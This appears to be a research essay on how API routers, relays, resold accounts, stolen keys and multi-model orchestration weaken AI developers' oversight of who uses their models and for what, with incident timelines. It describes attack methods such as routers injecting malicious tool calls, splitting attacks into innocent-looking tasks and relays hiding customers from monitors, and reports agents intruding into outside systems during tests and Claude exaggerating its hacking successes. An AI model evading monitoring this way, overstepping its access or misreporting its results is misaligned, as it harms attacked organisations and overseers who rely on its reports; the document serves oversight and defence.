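The insurer can also run its own router, usually called a gateway. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the attractions of routers, including managing keys in one place, reducing costs and switching to another model when one fails. LiteLLM, a gateway program, gets 92 million downloads a month, according to Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*.

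The gateway can identify the programmer who sent the request, but the host can identify only the insurer. From the gateway, the request can take any of the other three routes. Tech Trenches describes a router at a company called Brightwave that can reach the same Claude model through Anthropic, Bedrock or Google, and switches to another if one fails. One agent's job can therefore end up in the logs of three hosts even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

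Companies can also put one intermediary in front of another. For example, Cloudflare's guide *OpenRouter* explains how to send requests through Cloudflare's gateway before they reach OpenRouter.

| Route | Who knows the customer | Who can read the text | Who checks for misuse | Who keeps logs | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The developer | The developer's software, and approved staff if the software flags something | The developer | The developer, unless the contract forbids it | The developer |
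| Cloud, such as Bedrock | The cloud company | The cloud company's software, and for some models its staff | The cloud company, in some cases with the developer's software | The cloud company, or the customer under the new safeguards | The cloud company |
| Router, such as OpenRouter | The router, while the host usually knows only the router | The router, the host and any reseller between them | The host, plus whatever the router adds | The router keeps basic records, and the host follows its own rules | The router can block one customer, and the host can block the router |
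| Own gateway, such as LiteLLM | The company knows the employee, and the next party knows the company | The company and everyone further along | The host, plus whatever the company adds | The company and the host | The company can block the employee, and the host can block the company |

### When the answer changes on the way back

An intermediary that can read an answer can usually also change it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for routers that did so. They bought access to 28 routers on Taobao, Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the tool calls they passed back. Seventeen routers used AWS credentials that the researchers had planted in requests, and one used a planted key to take cryptocurrency.

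Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes two routers that hid what they were doing. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other targeted sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking anyone. A customer who tested either router briefly before trusting it would probably have noticed nothing.

About 2% of the routers altered tool calls and about 4% used the planted credentials. These rates come from free routers and cheap marketplace sellers, so they are weak evidence about large businesses with contracts and a reputation to protect. But a trustworthy router may forward requests to a less trustworthy one, and the customer normally sees only the first router in the chain. Liu and colleagues also set up poorly secured servers, and strangers soon began routing traffic through them, including 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding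 agent. In 401 of those sessions the agent could act without approval, so the owner of an unknown server could have made it run commands on someone else's computer.

Liu and colleagues found that no provider uses cryptography to guarantee that the tool call a customer receives is the one the model produced. This also undermines the host's records. Suppose Claude returns a harmless edit to the insurer's program and a dishonest router adds a destructive command. The host's log contains only the edit, which its filter approved, so an investigator who saw only that log would conclude that nothing had happened. The insurer's log contains the command, apparently from Claude, and an investigator relying on it would conclude that Claude had attacked the insurer.

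The insurer can defend itself by blocking risky commands, screening for unusual tool calls and keeping detailed logs. Crosley reports in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that screening flagged 89% of the plain insertions in the study but only about half of the disguised ones. These defences all help the insurer judge whether a call looks dangerous, but they can't establish where it came from.

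### Signed responses

Liu and colleagues propose that hosts sign their responses, as Crosley explains. The host would keep a secret key and publish a matching public one. It would use the secret key to compute a signature from each answer, then send the signature with the answer. The customer's harness would check the signature with the public key before running anything. If a router had changed even one character, the check would fail, and the router couldn't make a new valid signature without the secret key.

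A dishonest router might delete the signature. A 2026 draft on the website of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, deals with this by borrowing from the systems that authenticate email. Each host would publish a list of the addresses allowed to serve its models, its public keys, and a statement of whether it signs every response. If an unsigned response appeared to come from a host that had promised to sign everything, the harness would detect a problem. The signature would also cover the model's name, so a router that substituted a cheaper model would have trouble passing off that model's answers as those of the model requested.

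A signature on the answer doesn't stop a router from altering the insurer's instruction, in which case the host would sign a genuine answer to the wrong request. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) therefore proposes a signed addition to the response that also ties it to the request the customer sent. Honest routers can also break a signature, because many convert answers from different hosts into a single format. The signature can then be checked only if the router passes on the original text too.

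A signature also leaves the text readable to every router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* instead proposes running the router inside protected hardware, similar to Tetali's proposal to use confidential computing for safety checks. A signed command can still be harmful, because the signature proves only that the model produced it.

That proof would help oversight, because the host and the deployer could agree on what the model asked for. It would let a host show that its model didn't issue a destructive command, but would also stop the host from denying a command that its model did issue. This may be one reason progress has been slow. Crosley notes that the study found no major provider signing responses. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that any fix has to suit the incentives of users, routers and hosts, and suggests introducing protections in stages that each bring an immediate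 benefit. This seems more realistic than expecting every party to switch at once.

### Two million planted prompts

Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos tested what intermediaries and hosts did with the text they received. Its researchers, led by HD Moore, sent about two million prompts containing unique web links and credentials. Each link or credential appeared in only one request to one provider, so the researchers could trace any later use to the route that had leaked it.

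Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that at least three hosting companies had exposed data. In the worst case, attackers stole a couple of hundred planted AWS keys, tested some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Some resellers in a marketplace for model access could also read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools.

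OpenRouter responded in November by removing three hosts. It also withdrew 125 endpoints (addresses that each serve a particular model) from its zero-retention list until they pass new checks, some of them only as a precaution. It said that nobody had breached its own systems. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that OpenRouter didn't name the three. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, which cites OpenRouter's statement and the news site BleepingComputer, names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Each gave a different explanation:

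- Together AI said that a coding agent had exposed a login credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- Phala said that an attacker had broken into a server that handled requests to a DeepSeek model in October.
- Novita said that a configuration error had sent some requests to MiniMax, the developer of the model in question, from 28 May to 11 November.

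Novita's mistake probably did the least damage, but it matters most for oversight. For more than five months, some requests went to a company that the customer hadn't chosen. Without knowing which host handled a request, nobody can tell whose filter checked it or whose logs to search. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that Dragos mapped about 2,000 routes and found hundreds that included a system it couldn't identify.

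Zero data retention didn't reliably apply along these routes. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, says that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the secret links from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October, and from about two thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. This shows that the laboratory's systems extracted and used part of the text, but it doesn't prove that anyone read the prompts, because an automatic program may have opened the links.

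The models in the three hosts' accounts were open-weight models from Chinese developers, so the study isn't evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or the large clouds mishandle prompts. Leaks from weaker hosts can still affect those companies. UA.News reports that the thieves who took the planted AWS keys also tried to activate models on Bedrock. If the keys had been real, AWS would have seen what looked like an established customer starting to use a new model.

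### Can an intermediary add a check?

Defenders of intermediaries can reply that each extra party on the route is another chance to catch misuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a tool that lets one security team apply the same filters to all Bedrock use across an organisation's accounts. AWS says the filters block up to 88% of harmful content, which is a seller's best case rather than a measured average. Fastly's *Managing providers in AI Runtime Control* describes a gateway through which a company can see all the model services it uses and restrict which models its staff can reach.

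This reply is strong when the company is honest. The insurer, unlike Anthropic, knows whether its programmer is supposed to be working on premiums. The insurer's gateway could stop an agent from sending customer files to an unapproved model, or from running at 3 a.m. when nobody has scheduled it. These checks come on top of the host's, so the insurer loses nothing by adding them.

A cloud company mostly replaces the developer's checks with its own. Those checks may be an adequate substitute, because AWS has the customer's billing records and, since the summer, has also had stored traffic and reviewers for the strongest Claude models. A router can see one customer's use of several developers' models, which no single developer can. OpenRouter publishes monthly statistics on use across its platform, but it uses this data mainly for rankings and reports. When a request goes through a router,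 the host can no longer see which customer sent it.

The optional checks do little to stop a customer who wants to cause harm, because a criminal group can run LiteLLM too and will leave the filters off. The host then has to catch the misuse from the information in the requests.

A gateway also stores a company's keys in one place. On 21 October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, the second such compromise that year. Tech Trenches reports that this version could copy every provider key stored in a gateway's database. The attacker got in with the help of a master key that had been left in a public code repository in May and not revoked.

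## How much use reaches models through relays, resold accounts and stolen keys?

If a lawful router's customer misuses a model, the host can ask the router who the customer was. A relay's operator has no reason to answer, because the relay sells access that breaks the developer's rules. It sends customers' requests through a pool of accounts, some of which were stolen or opened under false names. Other sellers sell whole accounts, and thieves use stolen keys. In all these cases, the developer can still see which account is being used, but its registered owner isn't the person sending the requests.

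Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that was used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The account was a relay through which more than a dozen unrelated customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had produced the application in about an hour.

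### What an account no longer shows

A relay might have 20 accounts and 100 customers, and send each request through whichever account is free. An identity check shows, at best, that a real person opened each account. A region check locates the relay's server, not its customers. Each account's history can contain requests from all 100 customers, whose work may be spread across all 20 accounts. A monitor that groups similar requests across accounts would miss less of each customer's activity, but the developer still wouldn't know whom to ban.

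A stolen key comes with a genuine account history, but it is the history of the victim, who may have passed every check. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports Google's warning that theft shifts both the cost and the blame to the key's owner. It gives the example of an attacker who used one of METR's keys for about three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits. METR tests what models can do, so strange requests under its name might not have surprised anyone.

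Losing the customer's identity matters less when the developer would refuse a request from anybody. Anthropic's biology filter works the same way with or without a relay. One researcher in a region that Anthropic doesn't serve spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude, but the filter confined the work to the company's weakest models. The orthopoxvirus application got through because the same information can help to weaken a virus or strengthen one, and the filter allows much research of that kind. Whether to help with such research depends on who is asking. Anthropic concludes that it can't do so safely without evidence about the account and the institution behind it, which a relay hides.

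### Counting the relays

The largest count comes from Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic. It confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the total later passed 80,000, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. The first 10,867 were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them, so no single company could shut most of them down.

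Nearly all of that first group ran one of two publicly available programs. The scan may have been good at recognising those two and missed relays that ran anything else. The count could also overstate use, since a relay might serve a few colleagues who share a subscription rather than thousands of paying strangers.

The researchers also found that more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to a cluster of 304 relays in the United States, or about 13 addresses per relay. Applying that ratio to 80,000 relays would give only a weak estimate of use, at roughly a million addresses. The cluster may not be typical, and an address can represent one person or a whole office.

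Seventeen of the relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 GB and downloading about 1.4 GB. Team Cymru thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the prompts or answers, so it couldn't tell what the traffic was for. Ordinary coding agents might well produce the same imbalance, since their harnesses usually resend the whole history with each request.

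*Free tokens for sale*, a study by the login software company Okta, came closer to counting people. It examined a reseller that offered Claude at 5% to 15% of the official price. A status page that the reseller had left open by mistake showed 881 users, 872 of them active. The Hacker News reports nearly 970 users for a second reseller in the same study. Both counts are the resellers' own, and the first reseller probably defines "active" loosely, since it applies the word to 99% of its users. Okta found more than half a dozen such services and says they are a fraction of the market.

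The first reseller advertised that it used the free credits AWS gives new customers. If so, AWS hosted at least some of its traffic, and Anthropic may not have seen the false accounts.

Neither count measures how much of this use reaches the model the customer paid for. Okta warns that a reseller may advertise a leading model and deliver a cheaper one.

### Why people use them

Much of the demand probably comes from ordinary users. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian (2026) describes students, professors, hobbyists and programmers who buy access for as little as a tenth of the official price. Many couldn't buy it from Anthropic because the company doesn't serve China. Qian argues that the White House and Anthropic misread this market by treating relays mainly as a tool of a few Chinese AI laboratories. Her account is persuasive about the range of buyers, but she doesn't measure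 each group's share of the traffic.

Region limits also differ between developers. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, OpenAI and Google have supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which current US export law allows. Anthropic bars companies whose majority owners are in China, wherever the companies operate. Such a subsidiary may therefore be a lawful customer of OpenAI or Google but need a relay to reach Anthropic's models.

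Some buyers want privacy. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that 40% of 100 surveyed relay services took cryptocurrency, and Okta found that many sellers ask for no personal information. But a customer who hides from the developer this way exposes everything they send and receive to the relay. Jiang's *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned programmers about this in June.

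Criminals also want anonymity and a key that someone else pays for. AI companies that want to copy a model's abilities are a much smaller group of buyers, but they can send enormous numbers of requests. Buyers with these different motives use the same servers. Some relay operators save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data, so a student who wants cheap help with code may be supplying data to a company that is copying Claude.

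### Stolen keys

Keys are easy to find. Cyble's *When AI Secrets Go Public* (2026) counted more than 5,000 public code repositories and about 3,000 live websites that exposed ChatGPT keys. Thieves also collect keys with malware. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analysed data from 5,871 infected computers, which criminals had released as a free sample in August. The data contained 24 working API keys for AI services and 561 login tokens for Anthropic accounts, of which 164 had not expired. Someone who copies an unexpired token is already logged in and may never face a password or identity check. These studies count the keys and tokens available to thieves, who may use far fewer.

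Bitsight, a security company, followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* describes one product Bitsight found there, an agent that runs on stolen keys and searches other people's systems for weaknesses. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight couldn't verify this. Mentions of AI agents and two related subjects rose by 67% over the period, but forum members can talk about a tool without using it. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found that buyers often ask each other for help with the basics.

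Amazon has more direct evidence from its decoy servers, some of which posed as services for reaching AI models. From 3 October, attackers' agents sent these decoys the same data they would have sent a real host, including notes from their memory, so Amazon could read the agents' instructions and the results they recorded. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the agents searched for exposed AI applications, took the keys stored there, and used them to pay for more searching.

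The records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon says the agents hadn't necessarily broken into all of them. Columbus Post says Amazon couldn't independently verify every result. Amazon links the attackers to China with moderate confidence. Accounts differ on when the campaign ended. Cybernews says Amazon disrupted it on 5 November, while Columbus Post says agents were contacting the decoys until mid-November.

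Outsiders can rarely see the prompts sent with stolen keys. In 2024 the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked one of its own AWS keys and recorded how it was used. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports more than 75,000 prompts in two days, the vast majority of them sexual roleplay. Someone was apparently running a chatbot business on the stolen account. This was only one key, two years ago, but it suggests that not every stolen key is used by a hacker.

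### Copying models

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Companies do this lawfully with their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude's answers to build a rival. Its September report attributes these campaigns to Chinese companies "with high confidence":

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
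| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds. A busy coding agent can easily send more, so no single account needed to look unusual.

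Moonshot's case shows that a relay can hide a user's identity from the company that provides the model. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from users of its own model, Kimi, to Claude. In one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 of them through 5,380 false accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance records about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The user did not know that the help came from Claude, and was not listed among Anthropic's customers.

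Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its totals because they don't have its logs. The US government broadly agrees with Anthropic. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies and warned that relays "undermine traceability". The advisory is less precise, referring to "millions of exchanges" since late 2024, and some of its dates don't fit. It lists GPT-5, for example, among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Together, the two documents make large-scale copying very likely, but they are weaker support for any particular number.

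### What developers catch

The best argument that the developer still has some control is that all these cases were discovered. Anthropic closed the accounts it found, and it tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so it can ban them together. It can also demand proof of identity when it suspects resale.

Pooling also leaves traces. The three agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and for personal subscriptions that carry a whole company's traffic. Team Cymru found the relays without access to any developer's logs and passed their addresses to the affected developers.

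Filters can make copying less worthwhile even when the accounts stay open. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Banned users often regain access. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. The operator of a platform for virologists regained access within days of a ban in May. Qian explains that different people supply the accounts, run the relays and resell the access, so closing one relay leaves the others in business.

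Prices might show whether enforcement is working, but they are hard to interpret. Google found that the average advertised price of an AI account on criminal markets more than doubled during 2026. Bans may have made accounts scarcer, or better models may have increased demand. Resellers still offered Claude at a small fraction of the official price, so access can't have become very scarce.

### The missing share

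Calculating the share of use that is unauthorised requires the total number of requests and the number that came through relays, resold accounts and stolen keys. Developers know the total, but they know about only the unauthorised requests they have detected. A rise in detected cases could mean more misuse or better detection. The outside studies can't supply the missing number, because they count different things (servers, users, keys, forum posts) and often count the same activity twice. For example, one request can use a stolen key, pass through a relay and end up as training data.

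A developer could roughly estimate the number of relays by comparing its own list with someone else's. Suppose an outside scan finds 10,000 relays, the developer has separately flagged 4,000, and 2,000 appear on both lists. The developer has caught a fifth of the relays in the scan. If it catches the same fraction of all relays, the total is about 20,000. The true number would probably be higher, because carelessly run relays are likely to be on both lists and carefully run ones on neither. Team Cymru has given developers the addresses they would need for this comparison, but no developer appears to have published one.

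## What can each developer see when one job is split among several models?

Relays and stolen keys hide who is sending requests. A deployer can also hide a job's purpose, often unintentionally, by splitting the job among several developers' models so that no developer receives all of it.

Engineers call this division of work orchestration. Usually one model plans the job, hands parts of it to other models or agents, and combines what they return. The directing model treats the others as tools. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) put language models on the same list as web search and a code runner, each with a short description. To describe each model, they ran it on ten sample tasks and had another model write up the results.

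### Why companies mix models

One reason to split a job among several models is cost. Su and colleagues tested a system that called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps and used cheaper models or tools for the rest. It did better than an agent that used GPT-5 for every step.

The AI search company Perplexity sells an agent called Computer. According to VentureBeat, it splits a user's goal into subtasks and gives each to the model best suited to it. Fortune (2026) counted 19 models in Computer in February. Claude Opus 4.6 directed the work and wrote code, Gemini did in-depth research, and Grok handled light tasks where speed mattered.

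A second model can also check the first. In Microsoft's Researcher, GPT drafts a report and Claude then reviews it, by default for customers who have enabled Anthropic's models. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes Microsoft's claim that this raised Researcher's score on a test of research quality by 13.8%. The claim doesn't separate the benefit of using another developer's model from that of adding any second review.

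Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* provides the best evidence of how commonly companies mix models. It analysed data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, mostly up to March 2026. More than 70% of them used three or more models, but those models may come from one developer or work in unrelated products. 59% of requests to agents led to only one service call, and 18% led to three or more, so companies probably still split only a minority of jobs among several models. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because Datadog's customers use cloud services more than most companies do.

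### A market report in three parts

Suppose a Danish bicycle maker wants a report on whether to sell cargo bikes in Portugal. An employee gives the job to an open-weight model running on the company's own computer and mentions, in confidence, that the company may buy a small Portuguese rival.

1. The local model plans the report and writes five research questions about sales, prices, shops, subsidies and cycle lanes.
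2. The harness sends the questions to developer A's model, which searches the web and returns twelve pages of notes. One note records that sales of cargo bikes in Portugal fell by a third last year.
3. The local model picks out four pages of notes and adds the company's production costs. The harness sends these to developer B's model, which writes an eight-page report.
4. The local model adds a final page that recommends buying the rival.

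| Who | What their log contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | The five questions, the search results and all twelve pages of notes | The production costs, the report and the possible purchase |
| Developer B | Four pages of notes, the production costs and the eight-page report | The other eight pages of notes, the final page and the possible purchase |
| The local model's developer | Nothing | Everything |
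| The bicycle maker | The goal, the plan, every request and answer, and the finished report, if its harness saves them | The steps that A's and B's models took but didn't return |

If the board later asks why the report didn't mention the fall in sales, A can see in its log that its model found the figure, and B can see in its own log whether its model received it. If B's model didn't receive it, the local model left it out, and only the bicycle maker's records might explain why.

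Neither developer could answer the board alone, even with a better monitor. A monitor that groups related requests across accounts, like the one Brown and colleagues built, would still cover only the requests that reached the developer running it. If the company had sent its requests to both developers through one router, the router would have had both A's and B's text, but not the plan or the final page.

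B learned more than A because B's model needed the results to write them up. A directing model usually needs even more. When Claude directs the work in Perplexity's Computer, for example, Claude's host probably receives the user's goal, the plan and much of what the other models return. Splitting a job therefore hides its purpose from a developer mainly when the directing model runs somewhere else.

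The deployer may not be able to see the whole job either. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an organisation can control a whole system of agents by itself only if it governs every agent in the system. If the bicycle maker had bought the research from a supplier whose agent used three more models, the bicycle maker might have received only the notes.

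### Directing from the deployer's own computer

Companies have ordinary reasons to run the directing model themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). No data goes back to the model's provider, and the provider can't change or withdraw the model.

Criminals like the same features. Help Net Security reports that Bitsight studied criminal forums and found that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply between February and August. Even when these models run on rented servers, no provider logs what they do.

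The directing model can be small. In *Maestro* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters directed five others with 4 to 9 billion each, and all six were open-weight. Su and colleagues also showed that a weaker model can direct stronger ones.

But both of these small directors had special training, and models without it vary widely. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as directors on eight tasks, and GPT-5.4 did best on six. The open-weight models were less consistent. Kimi K2.5 was steadiest at handing out work, a large Qwen model was better at combining results, and a much smaller Qwen model was noticeably weaker at both.

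### How far open-weight models trail

A deployer who wants a stronger director can use one of the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that these models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. Under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the estimated gap was six months.

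Epoch warns that the true gap between open-weight and closed models may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune for the public tests, and the leading closed developers don't always release their strongest models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, objects that such comparisons use simple test setups instead of the harnesses in which developers train their models.

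AISI measured only hacking skills. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, the gap was almost seven months. Both gaps were smaller than most of those it had measured in 2025, which ran from six to ten months. AISI did little to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them. It also cautioned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

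Later tests suggest a somewhat larger gap in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap for GLM-5.3 at six to seven months as of October. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, the open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

None of these estimates measures how well a model directs other models. But on AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Perplexity had picked to direct Computer four months before GLM-5.2 came out. So an open-weight model that can direct the work on a market report probably already exists.

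The gap also leaves developers with some control. While hosted models are better, deployers have a reason to send them the hardest parts of a job, and the developer can refuse any part that is plainly harmful. Withholding the purpose also usually leads to worse work, because the model doesn't know what the work is for. Developer B's model could have compared the rival's shops with the bicycle maker's needs if anyone had told it about the possible purchase.

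### Could anyone put the pieces together?

Developers could share what they know about misuse. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, urges AI providers to join data-sharing programmes that give trusted organisations access to harmful prompts from several platforms. Bollinger and colleagues want the companies that run AI infrastructure to have broader arrangements with independent monitors. They point out that the cloud and API companies that can see agents' traffic are not the ones now looking for AI systems that escape control.

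Child abuse material is probably the easiest case for developers to share information about, because it is illegal in most countries and one prompt can be enough to identify it. Other prompts often contain personal data, which privacy laws may bar a developer from passing on, or business secrets that it has promised to protect. A developer that has promised a customer zero data retention may have no prompts to share. Rival developers could also break competition law if they swap details about customers and agree whom to refuse. They can more easily share technical evidence, such as the relay addresses that Team Cymru gave them.

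Even with full legal permission, one developer has to notice something before it can warn another. In the bicycle maker's case, neither A nor B would have sent a warning, because each received an ordinary request.

A shared identifier could connect requests that don't look suspicious on their own. The harness would attach the agent's or job's number to every request, whichever developer received it. An investigator with logs from both A and B could then match the research to the report. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

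Such a number would help honest companies, but a dishonest one could use a different number for each request. To prevent this, a trusted body would have to issue the numbers and check who was using them, which would be difficult when the directing model runs on a private computer. Companies might also object to a number that let outsiders connect all their work across developers.

In the bicycle maker's case, only the deployer's own records are complete. Datadog, which sells software for keeping such records, advises companies to trace each job across all the services it uses. The bicycle maker could then see which model dropped the sales figure and give an investigator the job's full history.

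Records from several models are harder to read than records from one. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) tested detectors for hidden malicious behaviour in agents. One reached 90.6% accuracy across different models, but it needed training examples from each model and a label showing which model had produced each record. A new model would have no protection until the deployer had collected enough examples. The paper suggests that developers agree on a standard format for these records.

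The deployer's records are most useful when the deployer wants to find a mistake. If the deployer is responsible for the misuse, it can delete its records or never keep any, and the developers then have only their separate logs.

### Reasons to stay with one developer

Splitting a job can also make the results worse, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now return some of their models' reasoning in an encrypted form that only the same developer's models can use. OpenAI's encrypted summaries of long conversations have the same restriction.

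Keeping this reasoning can improve results. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a multi-turn benchmark, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had changed two settings so that the model's hidden reasoning carried over between turns and the API condensed long histories automatically. The model also produced about a sixth as much output text.

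A deployer who changes developers halfway through a job can pass on a plain-text summary, but the new model has to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. According to the article, each developer trains its models to work in its own harness, so they often do worse in a general one. If one developer stores the agent's memory, another developer's model can't access it unless the deployer keeps a separate copy.

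This gives honest deployers a reason to do a whole job with one developer, which then receives the goal, the research and the writing. The ARC-AGI-3 result comes from OpenAI and covers only one benchmark. The strength of the reason also depends on the work. A coding agent that spends hours on one fault could lose a lot if the job moved to another developer, while a market report loses little, because the model writing it mainly needs the researcher's notes.

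Stored reasoning also covers only the part of the job that a developer's model does. The bicycle maker could let developer B keep the state of every writing session without telling B about the Portuguese rival.

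## How soon did developers notice when agents did harm?

A developer that sees only part of an agent's work can still limit the damage if it notices early enough. Reports on real incidents include some dates that help show how soon developers noticed. In two of the cases below, customers used Claude to break into other organisations. In the others, developers' own agents got into outside systems, usually during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The best documented of these is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets.

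The delays in the table run from the start of the intrusion named in each row.

| Incident | Began | Discovered | Who discovered it | Made public | Records that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign that used Claude | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 (delay unknown) | Anthropic | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic's records of the attackers' use of Claude |
| Operation against about 50 organisations | Unknown | Unknown, but by August 2026 | Anthropic | 10 September 2026 | Not stated |
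| Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July (2 days), and linked to OpenAI on 20 July (9 days) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face's own investigation, and files the agents had stored on another company's service |
| Three intrusions by Anthropic's agents | April 2026 for the earliest | 24 July 2026 (12 to 16 weeks for the earliest) | Anthropic | 30 July 2026 | Transcripts of 141,006 test runs |
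| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 (6 to 11 weeks) | Unknown | Unknown, but the government learned of it on 10 September | Unknown |

### Customers who used Claude to break in

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and left an estimated 80% to 90% of the work to Claude. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and kept track of the attack between sessions.

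Anthropic noticed the attack in mid-September 2025. It says the attack's sustained nature triggered detection, but doesn't say which measure detected it. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than anyone could type. If the volume of requests led to detection, a group that sent them more slowly could have avoided notice for longer.

By then a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. At one technology company, Claude had searched the databases, taken data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. The attackers also seem to have handed lasting access to other teams, and banning accounts couldn't remove that access. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them, so some probably stayed in use for part of that time. It announced the campaign on 13 November, about two months after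 noticing it.

The logs also needed checking, because Claude often exaggerated its success, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An investigator who trusted its reports would have counted too many victims.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report gives less information about timing. The operators behind the attacks on about 50 organisations were Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates. Their agents divided the work and kept target lists and stolen credentials between sessions. Before Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had taken hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It had also shown that it could change a retailer's live systems. Thirteen agents collected documents on a schedule, and some of the work continued while the operators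 were away.

Anthropic's account of this operation leaves out when it started, when the company noticed it and what prompted the investigation. One part of the operation turned up more than a dozen possible security flaws in a month, so the group probably had at least that long to operate. The saved credentials and target lists must have passed through Anthropic's systems whenever Claude used them, so later sessions contained evidence of earlier thefts. It isn't clear how soon any person or monitor connected that evidence.

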